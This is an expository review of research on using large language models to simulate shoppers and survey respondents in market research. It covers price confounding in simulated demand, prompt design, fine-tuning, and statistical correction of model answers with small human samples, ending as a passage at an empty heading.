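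GPT-4o mini, in its July 2024 release, then received each of the same product and price combinations 50 times. As the price rose, the share of people who said they would buy fell, but the model's share rose before it fell. The model was therefore less likely to buy a product at a near-zero price than at a moderate one. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), which reuses the experiment to test its own framework, stresses that a model can get even this simple decision wrong.

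The human answers are stated preferences, so people may well have exaggerated how much they would buy. That would shift the human curve but would hardly explain why the simulated curve slopes upwards at low prices. A fairer objection is that shops almost never give away ramen noodles, so the training text probably includes few examples of people deciding whether to take them. Some of the simulated curve's strange shape may come from testing prices that no seller would charge. But the 2023 test used a narrower price range, and GPT-4's demand was still almost flat.

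### What else changes with the price

In 2023, Gui and Toubia looked for the hidden changes by asking GPT-4 about them. After it gave its likelihood of buying Coca-Cola, they asked what Pepsi cost in the same store. It answered $4.50 when Coca-Cola was $4.91, and its answer rose as they raised the price of Coca-Cola. Across the 40 categories, the prices it gave for competing products also rose on average with the price of the product being tested. Its figures for past prices, prices in nearby shops and even the temperature outside changed with the price of Coca-Cola too.

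In a later test, GPT-4o mini filled in the blanks in a description of a shopping trip. When the prompt gave a higher price for the product, the model filled in a higher price for a rival brand, a later expiry date, and a higher price the last time the customer saw the product. The expiry dates may help explain the inverted U, since it is sensible to refuse very cheap yoghurt if it is about to go off in the imagined shop.

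Some of these findings are better evidence of confounding than others. A real customer might also suspect that very cheap yoghurt is old. That suspicion is one way price affects purchases, so a randomised experiment rightly includes it in the effect. But today's price cannot change the weather or what she paid last month, so a simulation that changes them is clearly wrong. A model might also report a higher price for Pepsi when asked, even if that price has little effect on its simulated purchases. The better test is to fix the rival's price and see whether demand becomes more sensitive, which Gui and Toubia did next.

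Researchers at Google DeepMind have since found similar changes in newer models, though not in a pricing study. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, gave simulated users an age and a sex and exposed each user to two conditions. In one set of tests, the user read one of two leading statements before an opinion question. In another, an assistant either praised or criticised a book or film. The researchers then asked about traits that neither condition could change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call such questions negative controls, and any difference in the answers between the two conditions points to a fault in the comparison.

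Lin and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions' shares for each answer. If 60% of the simulated users say they are Democrats and 40% Republicans after one statement, and the shares are reversed after the other, the distance is 0.2. Before any correction, they found substantial distances across models including Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash. The exact sizes are uncertain because some distance would appear by chance in any finite sample, and the Gemini tests used only 10 personas. But the general result supports Gui and Toubia, since the two conditions were supposed to differ only in what the user read or heard.

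### Adding detail to the prompt

If the confounding comes from details the model fills in, specifying more of them in the prompt should reduce it. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gui and Toubia added the price of competing products to the prompt and held it at the regular level while they varied the price of the main product. The average demand curve became more realistic. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because stating the competing price keeps it from varying with the main product's price.

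However, it is hard to know how much detail to include. The prompt could also state the customer's income, the weather, the date and the hour, and any variable it leaves out might still change with the price. Adding detail can also make the simulation worse, as it did when Gui and Toubia added that the customer knew the product's quality and cared more about quality than price. In theory, such a customer should still be more likely to buy when the price falls.

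Many commercial services rely on personas instead. For each product, Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini generate 500 personas, each with an age, income, occupation, household size and other characteristics. They left the price blank so that it could not influence these details. They then put each persona into a new prompt, varied the price and counted the purchases. Since every persona faced every price, the stated characteristics were the same at all prices, as in a proper experiment. Personas narrowed the gap with human answers less than the remedy Gui and Toubia eventually recommend, and a similar exercise in the 2023 version brought no significant improvement. This is probably because a persona describes the customer but not the shop, its other prices or the customer's past purchases, so the model still has to invent those.

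They then combined the two approaches for Coca-Cola by telling each of the 500 personas that a rival product cost $8.26, which was also Coca-Cola's regular price. The demand curve became a step, with practically every persona buying Coca-Cola at $8.26 or less and practically none buying it above that price. Mentioning the rival's price in the prompt had made the choice depend almost entirely on whether Coca-Cola cost more than the rival. Real customers differ in how much they like Coca-Cola, and many would not notice what the rival costs.

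Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question draws attention to. It also affects people. Gui and Toubia cite an argument by Bedi and Reibstein that conjoint studies exaggerate the value of minor features by listing them next to major ones. A researcher can avoid the problem with people by giving less detail, since they bring their own incomes and memories, but giving a model less detail brings the confounding back.

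The step in the demand curve may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The personas made purchase decisions at a temperature of 0, so a persona with a 55% chance of buying counts as a certain buyer. This makes any demand curve steeper around the price at which personas switch from buying to not buying. Gui and Toubia also considered giving the personas different rival prices. That would smooth the curve, but the curve would then describe a mixture of shops, so a manager could not use it to set a price in one particular shop.

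Lin and colleagues had more success with added detail when it was closely related to the treatment and the outcome. In the opinion survey, adding generic characteristics such as region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distance between the two groups for several models, but adding more closely related questions reduced it. For a pricing study, an equivalent might be the price the customer usually pays.

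*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) includes this kind of detail in its simulations of H&M customers with GPT-5-mini. A sample persona usually pays between $18.98 and $22.93 and mostly buys trousers. The prompt shows a pair of jeans with a list of prices and asks for the probability of a purchase at each one. The sample reply includes the explanation that discounts sharply raise this probability, which falls as the price nears the customer's usual spending. The past price can no longer vary, but it has become a reference point for the whole answer, much as the rival's price did for Coca-Cola. A single sample reply isn't enough to determine how far this distorts the curve.

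### Why better models may not solve the problem

Gui and Toubia think the problem lies in the question more than in the model. A prompt that describes a product at $4.99 and asks whether the customer would buy it can mean at least two things:

- What would the customer do if somebody set the price to $4.99? In the notation of causal inference, this asks for P(Y | do(D)).
- What does a customer do when the price happens to be $4.99? This asks for P(Y | D).

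The answers generally differ, for the same reason that b differs from β. An experimenter wants the first answer, but a model trained mostly on records of ordinary life will tend to give the second. Extra detail can make the prompt more ambiguous. For example, a prompt that mentions a price, a soda tax, the sugar content and a health article the customer has read does not identify which of them the researcher is varying.

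The formal result starts from this ambiguity. Let q₁ and q₂ be two questions with different correct answers, a₁ and a₂. A prompting strategy s turns each question into a prompt, and a model f turns each prompt into an answer (strictly, a probability distribution over answers). If the strategy turns both questions into the same prompt p, the model gives the same answer, f(p), to both. That answer cannot equal both a₁ and a₂, so no model can be right about both questions.

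The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a model that answers both questions correctly from one prompt. A model could still always interpret the prompt as an experimenter would, and so answer q₁ correctly every time. Developers could train a model to do that, though it would serve users who meant q₂ less well. Gui and Toubia accept that fine-tuning can make a model good at predicting experiments like those in its training data. Whether future models remain confounded in price tests depends on which interpretation they use by default, which the theorem doesn't determine.

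Gui and Toubia also argue that a model fine-tuned on experimental results could still learn the wrong effect of price. Suppose a firm randomises the price of Coca-Cola, finds that purchases fall by 10 points per dollar, and trains a model on the results. The 10 points are the true effect. But if the prompts never mention the randomisation, the model might treat the results like ordinary sales data, in which, as in the earlier example, a distortion of +6.4 points hides part of the effect. Correcting for a distortion that isn't there would give an effect of -16.4 points. The model could still reproduce the experiment perfectly but get a new question wrong, such as what happens when Pepsi's price changes. Gui and Toubia present this as a possibility that fine-tuning does not rule out, and have not observed it inside a model.

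More capable models might even make the problem worse, because they are better at inferring a whole situation from a few clues. Lin and colleagues take this view and point out that the two smallest and oldest models in their film test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little. But in their opinion survey, Gemma-3-4B drifted much more than the other models.

### Telling the model about the experiment

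Gui and Toubia favour removing the ambiguity by describing the experiment in the prompt. They call this unblinding, because researchers normally keep human participants blind to the design. In the 2023 version, they proposed telling the model that the store had set the price at random. A random price carries no information about Pepsi, the customer's income or the weather, so a model that uses this fact properly should not vary them with the price.

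A researcher can unblind the model by keeping one price per prompt and adding a description of the design, or by showing all the prices together and saying how they were chosen. Showing several prices without that explanation does not count as unblinding in Gui and Toubia's sense, so the H&M prompt above remains ambiguous. Gui and Toubia first demonstrated the most direct version, which has no simulated shopper. They told GPT-4o mini that it was an expert in consumer behaviour and described the 1,000 respondents, the random prices, the regular price and the exact wording of the question. They asked it to predict the share of respondents who would buy at each price. Its predictions still deviated from the human answers, but less than those from the other remedies the researchers had tried.

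The predictions also depended on which prices the description listed. Gui and Toubia compared one experiment covering prices from zero to twice the regular price with two that covered the lower and upper halves of that range. The combined curve from the two halves did not match the curve from the single experiment. The list should make no difference, because respondents saw only one price per product. Telling GPT-4o mini that the researchers had chosen the prices arbitrarily did not fix the mismatch. Predictions from o1-mini varied less with the range, and those from o1-preview varied less still. Both are early OpenAI reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

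In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gui and Toubia compared blinded and unblinded prompts across a wider set of models, with and without built-in reasoning. Unblinding improved the fit to human answers for every model, by anywhere from 1% to over 60%. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the range is so wide that a researcher can't count on a large gain from an untested model.

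They also combined unblinding with fine-tuning. To test how robust the result was, they mixed 10,000 unrelated observations from a dataset of Amazon purchases into the training examples. The predictions held up better with unblinded prompts. This fits the theorem. The Amazon examples show a product and a price and ask whether the customer bought it, which is almost the same form as a blinded experimental question. Training on both teaches the model two different relationships between price and purchases under nearly the same prompt, and adding a description of the experiment lets the model distinguish them.

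### Simulation or forecast?

Unblinding, or telling the model how the prices were set, may improve the fit because the model then simulates shoppers properly, or because the prompt reveals an experiment and the model predicts the usual result. The expert prompt is explicitly a request for a forecast. An unblinded prompt that keeps the simulated shopper is harder to classify, because it gives the simulated shopper information that the human respondents never had.

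Some evidence suggests that naming an experiment can by itself lead a model to produce the textbook result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran versions of the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person judges the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine group task, but it did so in 83% of the critical trials when the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch experiment. Asch's human participants followed the group in about a third of them. The model sometimes stated the correct length before giving the group's answer.

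The label had no real effect on two Llama models, and it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity to only 39% when Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols. Also, unlike a prompt that names an experiment, an unblinded price prompt describes a procedure without naming a famous finding. But demand estimation has a famous finding too, that demand falls as price rises, and a model that had learned only this rule could produce a falling demand curve once the prompt made clear that the study was about price.

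A falling curve after unblinding is therefore weak evidence that the model simulates shoppers. A more informative test would be whether unblinding improves predictions of which products have the most price-sensitive customers, or of experiments with surprising results. An average over 40 products tells us little about either. Direct forecasts have a mixed record too. In Nelson's test, some models gave a uniform elasticity of -1, which looks more like a rule of thumb than knowledge of the customers.

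*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for simulations of groups of people, gives the opposite advice about blinding, requiring that simulated participants be unaware of the experiment. The paper tested for this by giving the instructions from 576 studies to six frontier models and asking them to infer each simulation's purpose. Only about 17% of the simulations of strategic games and social dilemmas met the requirement. In that field at least, models can apparently often work out the purpose without being told. A purchase question with a single price reveals less about its purpose, but a long series of similar questions may reveal as much.

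Both sides are partly right, because they are worried about different errors. Too little detail about the design in the prompt may let other things vary with the price, while too much may lead the model to give the expected answer. The choice of prompt also depends on what the researcher needs. A firm that only wants to know how many units it would sell at $5 can use any good forecast. A researcher who wants to know which customers would stop buying, and why, needs simulated individuals, which the expert prompt doesn't provide.

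### Diapers with a stated rival price

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025), a study by two marketing researchers at MIT, is a useful comparison because its prompt is blind but states the rival's price. Sun and Zhang told GPT-4o that it was in a store to buy diapers and could choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents each and raised Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They cite Gui and Toubia's warning about ambiguous prompts and say they reduced the problem by giving the competitor's price and describing each brand.

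Their main purpose was to find a cheaper way to measure a model's choices. Instead of asking the same question many times and counting the answers, Sun and Zhang read the probabilities from which the program draws each token. They find the first point in the reply at which the choice becomes clear, such as the "P" in "I would choose Pampers". They take the probabilities of the available options at that point and rescale them so that they add up to one:

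b(j) = P(j) / [sum of P over all the options]

If the program gave "P" a probability of 0.57 and "H" 0.38, with "neither" negligible and the rest spread over irrelevant words, the value for Pampers would be 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%. Sun and Zhang call this the model belief. It can vary between runs because the words before the choice are not always the same, so they average it over several runs. They prove that at a temperature of 1 this average approaches the same share as counting choices would, usually with much less noise. To get within 10% of the final price coefficient 95% of the time, they needed 5 runs per price with model belief and 93 with counted choices.

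The method is harder to apply to reasoning models, which may weigh several options before deciding and often do not show the steps. It also does not measure how accurately a model reproduces people's choices. Sun and Zhang's "ground truth" is the share of GPT-4o's own choices over 1,000 runs at each price. They say so clearly and leave the comparison with real customers to others.

Demand mostly falls as the price rises, as expected. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they were priced below 30 cents, and about half the time at 34 cents. This fits Gui and Toubia's claim that stating a rival's price makes simulated demand more realistic, but other differences could also explain the result. GPT-4o is a larger model than GPT-4o mini, and the prices stayed close to normal, with no run offering free diapers.

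Their other worry, about prominence, also seems to apply here. Demand begins to drop just where Pampers becomes more expensive than Huggies, and when Sun and Zhang left out the brand descriptions in a side test, GPT-4o tended simply to compare the two prices. Their logit gives a price coefficient of -0.463 for each one-cent increase. At 34 cents, where Pampers has half the sales, this implies an elasticity of about -8, so Pampers would lose nearly a quarter of its buyers if it raised its price by one cent. Demand is far less elastic in the supermarket studies that Gui and Toubia cite. GPT-4o seems to have reacted far too strongly to price when it was given a rival's price, whereas GPT-4 had hardly reacted without one.

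Pampers' share also rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents. Sun and Zhang suggest that round numbers are more common in writing and that a model may process them differently. If so, neither an invented rival nor an ambiguous experiment causes this error, and telling the model that the price was random would probably not remove it.

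## The view that model answers are useful only after correction with human data

Round-number effects, invented rival prices and an inflated preference for pancake toothpaste are unrelated errors, and a prompt that removes one may leave the others in place. Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for the right prompt. Instead, they ask people a small number of the same questions, measure how the model's answers differ, and adjust its remaining answers accordingly. They don't need to know why the model is wrong. If simulated shoppers react too weakly to price because the model assumes a more expensive rival, human answers at several prices will still reveal the weak reaction.

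For correction to work, the model's raw answers must be informative about human choices, but they need not be accurate. If a model refused everything people would buy and bought everything they would refuse, a researcher who noticed the pattern could reverse every answer and get them all right. Correction would not help if the model answered at random, because its answers would be unrelated to what people choose.

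### Training the model on an earlier survey

One way to use human data is to fine-tune the model on it. A firm often has survey data on its existing products but wants to know about a feature it has never asked about. Brand and colleagues imitated this situation by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of their surveys, then giving it the questions from another survey that different people had answered.

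Each survey supplied about 3,600 training examples that paired a prompt with a person's choice. Training was cheap, at $8 per million tokens, but querying the tuned model cost several times the standard rate.

The first toothpaste survey served as training for the one with unusual flavours, and the first laptop survey for the one with built-in projectors:

| Feature | In the training survey? | Value before fine-tuning | Value after fine-tuning |
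|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | Yes | About three times the human value | Close to the human value |
| MacBook rather than Surface | Yes | Wrong sign | Right sign |
| Larger laptop screen | Yes | Wrong sign | No better |
| Cucumber toothpaste | No | Wrong sign | Right sign, within 30% of the human value |
| Pancake toothpaste | No | Wrong sign | Right sign, but -$2.40 against about -$7.00 |
| Laptop projector | No | About three times the human value | Close to the human value |

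The results for the new features are the most useful, since a firm that already has survey data on fluoride has little need for a model's estimate. After fine-tuning, the model's answers would have given a toothpaste maker reason to avoid both flavours. In all the surveys tested, the model also chose to buy nothing about as often as people did, or at least came closer to doing so than before. A general increase in price sensitivity could explain part of the improvement, because it would shrink every dollar value, including that of a projector the training data never mentioned. But it wouldn't explain why the value of laptop storage, which had been too low, also became more accurate.

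The tuned model got the preference between 13-inch and 15-inch laptop screens wrong, which is odd because its training survey contained thousands of human choices between them. A firm therefore can't assume that a tuned model will be right about the features in the firm's own survey.

Training a model on human data about one product can worsen its estimates for a related one. When Brand and colleagues trained the model on laptops and asked about tablets, its values for brand, storage and memory moved further from the human ones. Its value for a larger screen moved closer in dollars but changed to the wrong sign. They suggest that the products' different ranges of specifications partly explain this, since the most storage any tablet offered, 256 GB, was the least any laptop offered. A model that learned from laptop buyers that 256 GB is poor may misjudge people who see it as the best available.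 The tablet estimates were also the worst before training.

Fine-tuning didn't recover the differences between groups of customers either. It seems to correct the model's answers for the average customer within one product category. Brand and colleagues discovered that the correction was limited to that category only by surveying people about tablets, and they couldn't have detected this from the tuned model's replies alone.

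### Why pooling human and model answers fails

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, leave the language model unchanged and correct its answers statistically. Their approach responds to the failure of a simpler one, which pools human and model answers in one dataset and fits the logit model to all of them.

Suppose people buy in a share h of the questions, the model buys in a share a, and there are r model answers for every human one. The pooled share is

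(h + r × a) / (1 + r)

which misses the human share by r / (1 + r) × (a − h). With ten model answers for each human one, ten elevenths of the gap between model and people remains. Collecting more answers in the same proportion does nothing to reduce it. It only makes the wrong number more precise.

Even a fairly accurate model can misestimate how often people buy. Wang and colleagues give a simple case in which a person agrees with the model's answer with the same probability, whether that answer is yes or no. If the model answers yes to buying 80% of the time and people agree with its answers 90% of the time, people buy in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. The model overestimates purchases because its wrong yeses (8% of cases) outnumber its wrong noes (2%). These errors would cancel out only if the model answered yes exactly half the time.

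### The correction step by step

Wang and colleagues divide the questions into a small set that both people and the model have answered and a large set that only the model has answered. The procedure is then:

1. In the small set, estimate the probability of each human choice from the features of the products and the option the model chose. Call this g(j | x, z), where j is the human choice, x the features and z the model's choice.
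2. Apply g to every question in the large set. The result is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a person would buy and a 30% chance that she would not.
3. Fit the logit to these probabilities, as if 0.7 of a person had bought and 0.3 had not.

In the third step, the weights β are those that maximise

Sum over questions i and options j of g(j | x_i, z_i) × ln P(j | x_i, β)

where P is the ordinary logit probability. For the first step, Wang and colleagues use a small neural network, and they report that logistic regression and other methods led to the same general conclusions.

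As an invented example, suppose a survey offers toothpastes with various flavours and ingredients at $4 or $6. People and the model have both answered the same 100 questions, and the model has answered another 1,000, with half of each set at each price. To keep the arithmetic short, the correction uses only the price and the model's answer:

| Price | Model's answer | Questions | People who bought | Rate |
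|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Buy | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| $4 | Don't buy | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| $6 | Buy | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| $6 | Don't buy | 20 | 2 | 10% |

In the large set, the model bought 70% of the time at $4 and 65% at $6. The corrected share at $4 is 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 20% = 55%, and at $6 it is 0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 10% = 36%. With only two prices, the price coefficient is the change in ln[share / (1 − share)] divided by the $2 difference in price:

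| Answers used | Share buying at $4 | Share buying at $6 | Price coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only (100) | 60% | 34% | -0.53 |
| Model only (1,000) | 70% | 65% | -0.11 |
| Pooled (1,100) | 69% | 62% | -0.15 |
| Corrected (1,000) | 55% | 36% | -0.39 |

A feature with a coefficient of 0.78 would be worth $2 at the corrected price coefficient but about $5 at the pooled one.

The corrected shares also differ from the human-only ones. The model answered "buy" for 80% of the $4 toothpastes in the small set but only 70% of those in the large one, which suggests that the small set happened to contain unusually attractive products. The correction adjusts for this, but each rate it uses is based on few human answers. If three of the ten people in the second row had bought instead of two, the corrected share at $4 would have been 58%, and collecting more model answers would not have shown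 which figure was right.

### What the correction guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that as both sets grow, the corrected weights approach those that a logit would have if it were fitted to unlimited human answers. They aim for the best available logit approximation and do not assume that the logit describes people correctly.

The proof needs two other assumptions. The questions in the two sets must come from the same distribution, so a correction learned on laptops is not guaranteed to work for tablets. The form chosen for g must also be able to represent the true relationship between human choices, model choices and features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but argue from their experiments that it does little harm in practice.

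They also derive a limit on the error for a finite sample. Once there are enough model answers, the limit depends mainly on the number of human answers and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so halving the limit takes about four times as many human answers.

An older method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the assumption about g. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for combining a few true measurements with many machine predictions. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the model's average error in the small set from its average over the large set. In the toothpaste example, the model overstated purchases at $4 by 20 points in the small set, so the estimate is 70% − 20% = 50%. This method is also right on average, but it treats every yes from the model as equally overstated, so it uses less of the information in the small set.

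### Vaccines and sports cars

Wang and colleagues' main test used a survey of 1,971 American adults from July 2020. Each respondent faced five choices between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin, endorsements and other attributes. The attributes did not include price, so the study gives a weight for each attribute but no WTP. Wang and colleagues left out respondents who never chose a vaccine, because many public models will not decline vaccination.

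The researchers combined 50 to 200 human answers with 1,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They calculated each method's average percentage error in the weights, treating the weights estimated from the human survey as the truth. With 100 human answers and a basic prompt, pooling in GPT-4o's answers raised the error by 17 percentage points compared with using the human answers alone, while the correction lowered it by 8 points.

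Better models and more careful prompts did not bring the raw answers closer to human answers. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o go through the vaccines feature by feature before choosing, the pooled error rose. They suspect that such answers are too rational to resemble those of real respondents. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 50 human answers helped, but the pooled error was still 8 points higher than with human data alone. Correcting the tuned model's answers brought it almost 10 points lower, so fine-tuning and correction can work together. With 100 human answers, the basic form of prediction-powered inference raised the error by about 18 to 25 points in the cases where it gave usable estimates, and an improved form raised it by 4 or 5 points.

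The version published in *Marketing Science*, *Large Language Models for Market Research*, reports in its abstract that the correction saves between 24.9% and 79.8% of the human data needed to reach the same accuracy with human answers alone. Both figures come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. With 50 human answers, the correction saved 79.8%, matching the accuracy of roughly 250 human answers alone. With 200, it saved 24.9%, matching about 270. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a basic prompt, it saved nothing at 200. The method therefore helps most when a firm can afford very few respondents. OpenAI funded the research, and all the language models in these tests were its own.

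In the second dataset, which does include price, 200 people each made ten choices among three sports cars costing $30,000, $35,000 or $40,000. Pooling 50 human answers with GPT-4o's uncorrected answers to a basic prompt raised the error by 293 points compared with using the human answers alone, whereas using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers instead lowered it by 34. After correction, the error was below the human-only level with both models, by 26 points for GPT-4o and 38 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a strong argument for correction, since a firm would have had no reason to expect the older model to do better.

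The savings on sports cars ranged from 47% to 60% with 50 human answers. With 200 answers, they ranged from 5% to 20%, and most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These figures average errors over all features, so they don't show how accurate the price coefficient was.

### Delivery choices and reweighted personas

*Agentic Economic Modeling*, by researchers at Amazon and three universities, applies the same correction to online shopping. In its conjoint data, respondents chose among four online stores with different delivery terms and one physical store. The data contain over four million observations on about 1,500 products, but the reported test covers only one product, which the researchers picked at random. They kept the answers of 10% of that product's respondents and used language models to generate answers for the rest.

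| Answers used | Change in error compared with the 10% human sample alone (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.1 |
| Human sample pooled with raw Claude answers | -8.4 |
| Corrected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | -16.6 |
| Corrected answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | -16.5 |

Pooling helped here, unlike in the vaccine study, probably because Claude's answers alone gave weights about as accurate as those from the human sample. Averaging two estimates with different errors often reduces the total error. Correction still did about twice as well as pooling. After correction, Qwen3-4B, which was trained on surveys of other products, did no better than Claude, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to test fine-tuning.

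The second test used a field experiment in which a retailer added new features to its faster delivery options in some parts of the United States, and the share of orders using same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points. The experiment covered 906 areas, each defined by the first three digits of a postcode. The researchers asked whether the retailer could have run the experiment in a tenth of these areas and simulated the rest.

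The researchers generated about 17,000 personas from real customers' records and sampled 3,806 past orders. For each pairing of a persona and an order, a language model chose a delivery option or abandoned the purchase, either with or without the new features. The human data contained only the total shares for each area, so the researchers could not compare the model's individual choices with human ones. They therefore corrected the mixture of personas instead of the individual answers.

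A small neural network scores each pairing using the persona's age, gender, income and education and the details of the order. Within an area, the logit's exponential formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the simulated share of same-day delivery is the total weight of the pairings that chose it. If four of an area's ten pairings choose same-day delivery, equal weights give a simulated share of 40%. If the real share is 25%, training changes the scores so that the combined weight of those four moves towards 25%. The network trains on all the areas with human data at once, so it has to learn which characteristics generally get too much or too little weight. It can then weight the pairings in an area where nobody ran the experiment.

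In areas whose human results were not used in training, this method estimated an effect of -65 basis points, with a margin of error of 10. The full human experiment gave -60, with a margin of 8. Because simulated choices are so easy to generate in large numbers, a standard calculation would have made the method's margin far too small. The researchers instead estimated it by repeating the whole procedure 20 times with resampled personas and areas, retraining the network each time. They found it harder to predict a later period than other areas.

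### What the language model adds

A statistical model fitted to the same human answers might do just as well as a corrected language model, except on features that the human survey left out. A logit fitted to the first laptop survey has no weight for a projector, so it cannot value one. The fine-tuned language model could, and its estimate was close to the human figure. It clearly supplied something that the survey data did not contain, but the evidence covers only one laptop feature and two toothpaste flavours, and the newer GPT-4o came close to the human value of the projector without fine-tuning.

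The objection is harder to answer for features that the survey covers. Wang and colleagues say that once the product features are fixed, a respondent's choice and the model's choice are unrelated, because the model has no access to that person's thoughts. So if we knew exactly how human choices depend on the features, the model's answer would add no information. If the logit also described people exactly, an ordinary fit to the human answers would already be as precise as possible in a large sample.

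Any gain must therefore come from the ways real studies fall short of this ideal. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this gain into three parts. Three of the four researchers who wrote it also wrote the earlier paper.

- The large set shows which questions are typical, as in the toothpaste example.
- The model's output can summarise a complicated set of features in a form that is easier to learn from, even if it contains no new information.
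- The output may contain information about the respondent that the features lack, for instance when the model has read a detailed persona.

A researcher could get the first of these gains without a language model, since it requires only the unanswered questions and a statistical model to predict the answers. The other two depend on what the language model produces, but part of the third may come from the personal details in the persona rather than from how the language model uses them, because a researcher could give the same details directly to a statistical model.

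Lu and colleagues also propose a new estimator that treats the model's output as one more feature for predicting human choices. For a simple share of buyers, it amounts to

average prediction over all questions + average of (human answer − prediction) over the questions people answered

If the predictions are 10 points too high everywhere, the second term removes the 10 points. Poor predictions therefore make the result less precise than good ones would, but they do not bias it, and g no longer needs the right form. Lu and colleagues prove that when the researcher chooses at random which questions people answer, the method is never less precise in large samples than human data alone.

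In their own vaccine study, the language model predicted only 54% of choices correctly, yet the method halved the error and cut the need for human answers by over 75%. In a retail pricing study, they used "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The twins bought 30% of the time and the real people 44%, but the method still beat the alternatives. Because all the alternatives received the same predictions, that comparison shows the advantage of the new formula over older ones. The comparison with human data alone measures all three gains together, so neither comparison isolates the language model's contribution.

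In the original vaccine study, correction with 50 human answers lowered the error by 13 to 17 points for every combination of model and prompt, even though the errors in the raw model answers were spread over about 30 points. Wang and colleagues reasonably present this as robustness. But it may also mean that the model's answers matter little and that most of the improvement comes from the first step, for example because it smooths out noise in a tiny human sample. Better model answers did help, with the fine-tuned GPT-4o giving the largest reduction, but the largest and smallest reductions differed by only 3 points.

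The effect of adding people supports the same conclusion. The results imply that the human-only error fell by about 13 points between 50 and 200 human answers, while the corrected error for the fine-tuned GPT-4o changed by less than one point. If the added answers had steadily improved the correction's estimate of how people differ from the model, the corrected error should have fallen too. A direct test would be to repeat the procedure with the model's answers shuffled at random among the questions, since an unchanged error would show that the model was contributing nothing.

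In the delivery experiment, the human results from the calibration sample alone, which covered a tenth of the areas, gave an estimated effect of -57 basis points with a margin of 27. This is slightly closer to the full result of -60 than the simulation's -65, but much less certain. To match the simulation's margin of 10 with human results alone, a firm might have to run the experiment in about seven times as many areas, so the potential saving is large.

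Some of that precision may come from sources other than the language model. The network that sets the weights also takes as input whether an order carried the new delivery features. It could learn from the human data to give less weight to same-day choices in those orders, and so reproduce the effect even if the simulated shoppers had ignored the features. The customers' demographic records would also be informative in an ordinary regression.

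The narrow margin also depends on choosing the right correction. The researchers applied a second method to the same areas and simulated choices, using a network to predict each human choice and then averaging the predictions. This method gave -39 with a margin of 9, a range that excludes the true effect. The researchers acknowledge that their margins do not cover the error from using the wrong kind of correction. Both -65 and -39 lie within the range of the small human experiment, so the retailer could not have used that experiment's estimate of the effect to choose between them.

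## Whether the measured trade-offs are stable enough to count as preferences

A correction learned from human answers works only while the model keeps answering in the same way, so if rewording the question changes the model's answers, the researcher has to measure the correction again. Sensitivity to wording is a more basic problem for uncorrected estimates. A person who would pay $3 extra for fluoride should still pay about $3 if the survey says "is priced at" instead of "costs". If a model's willingness to pay doubles after such a change, there is no good reason to report either figure as a valuation.

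A prompt change is a fair test of stability only if it would not change a person's WTP. A model should value a hotel room more if it includes breakfast, and it has reason to give price less weight if the traveller's employer is paying. The dispute is about how far a model's WTP moves when the prompt changes in ways that would not affect a person's, and about which changes those are.

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

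The hotel-room study by Reusens and colleagues tested WTP under an unusually wide range of prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o (the August 2024 release) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (a preview from February 2026) each made 240 choices between two rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The features and prices came from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan, who had estimated what guests would pay at a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong. With no information about the user, the models' choices implied these values, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

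| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for the guest's use | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

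All three models valued the view and the floor less than the guests did, and valued club access and free cancellation much more. Gemini came closest to the guests on every feature except the view, though on the floor it was only a few cents closer than GPT-4o. The logit also fitted Gemini's choices best. Its pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features explain nothing and 1 when they explain every choice, was 0.92 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama.

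The gaps between models and guests are hard to interpret because the models were acting as a user's assistant rather than imitating a guest. An assistant that knows nothing about the user's plans may sensibly prefer a booking the user can cancel. The prompt also named no city, while the guests knew which harbour they would see. The human figures therefore serve only as a reference. Adjusting them for inflation raises them by 18% but changes none of the main comparisons.

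### How far the values moved

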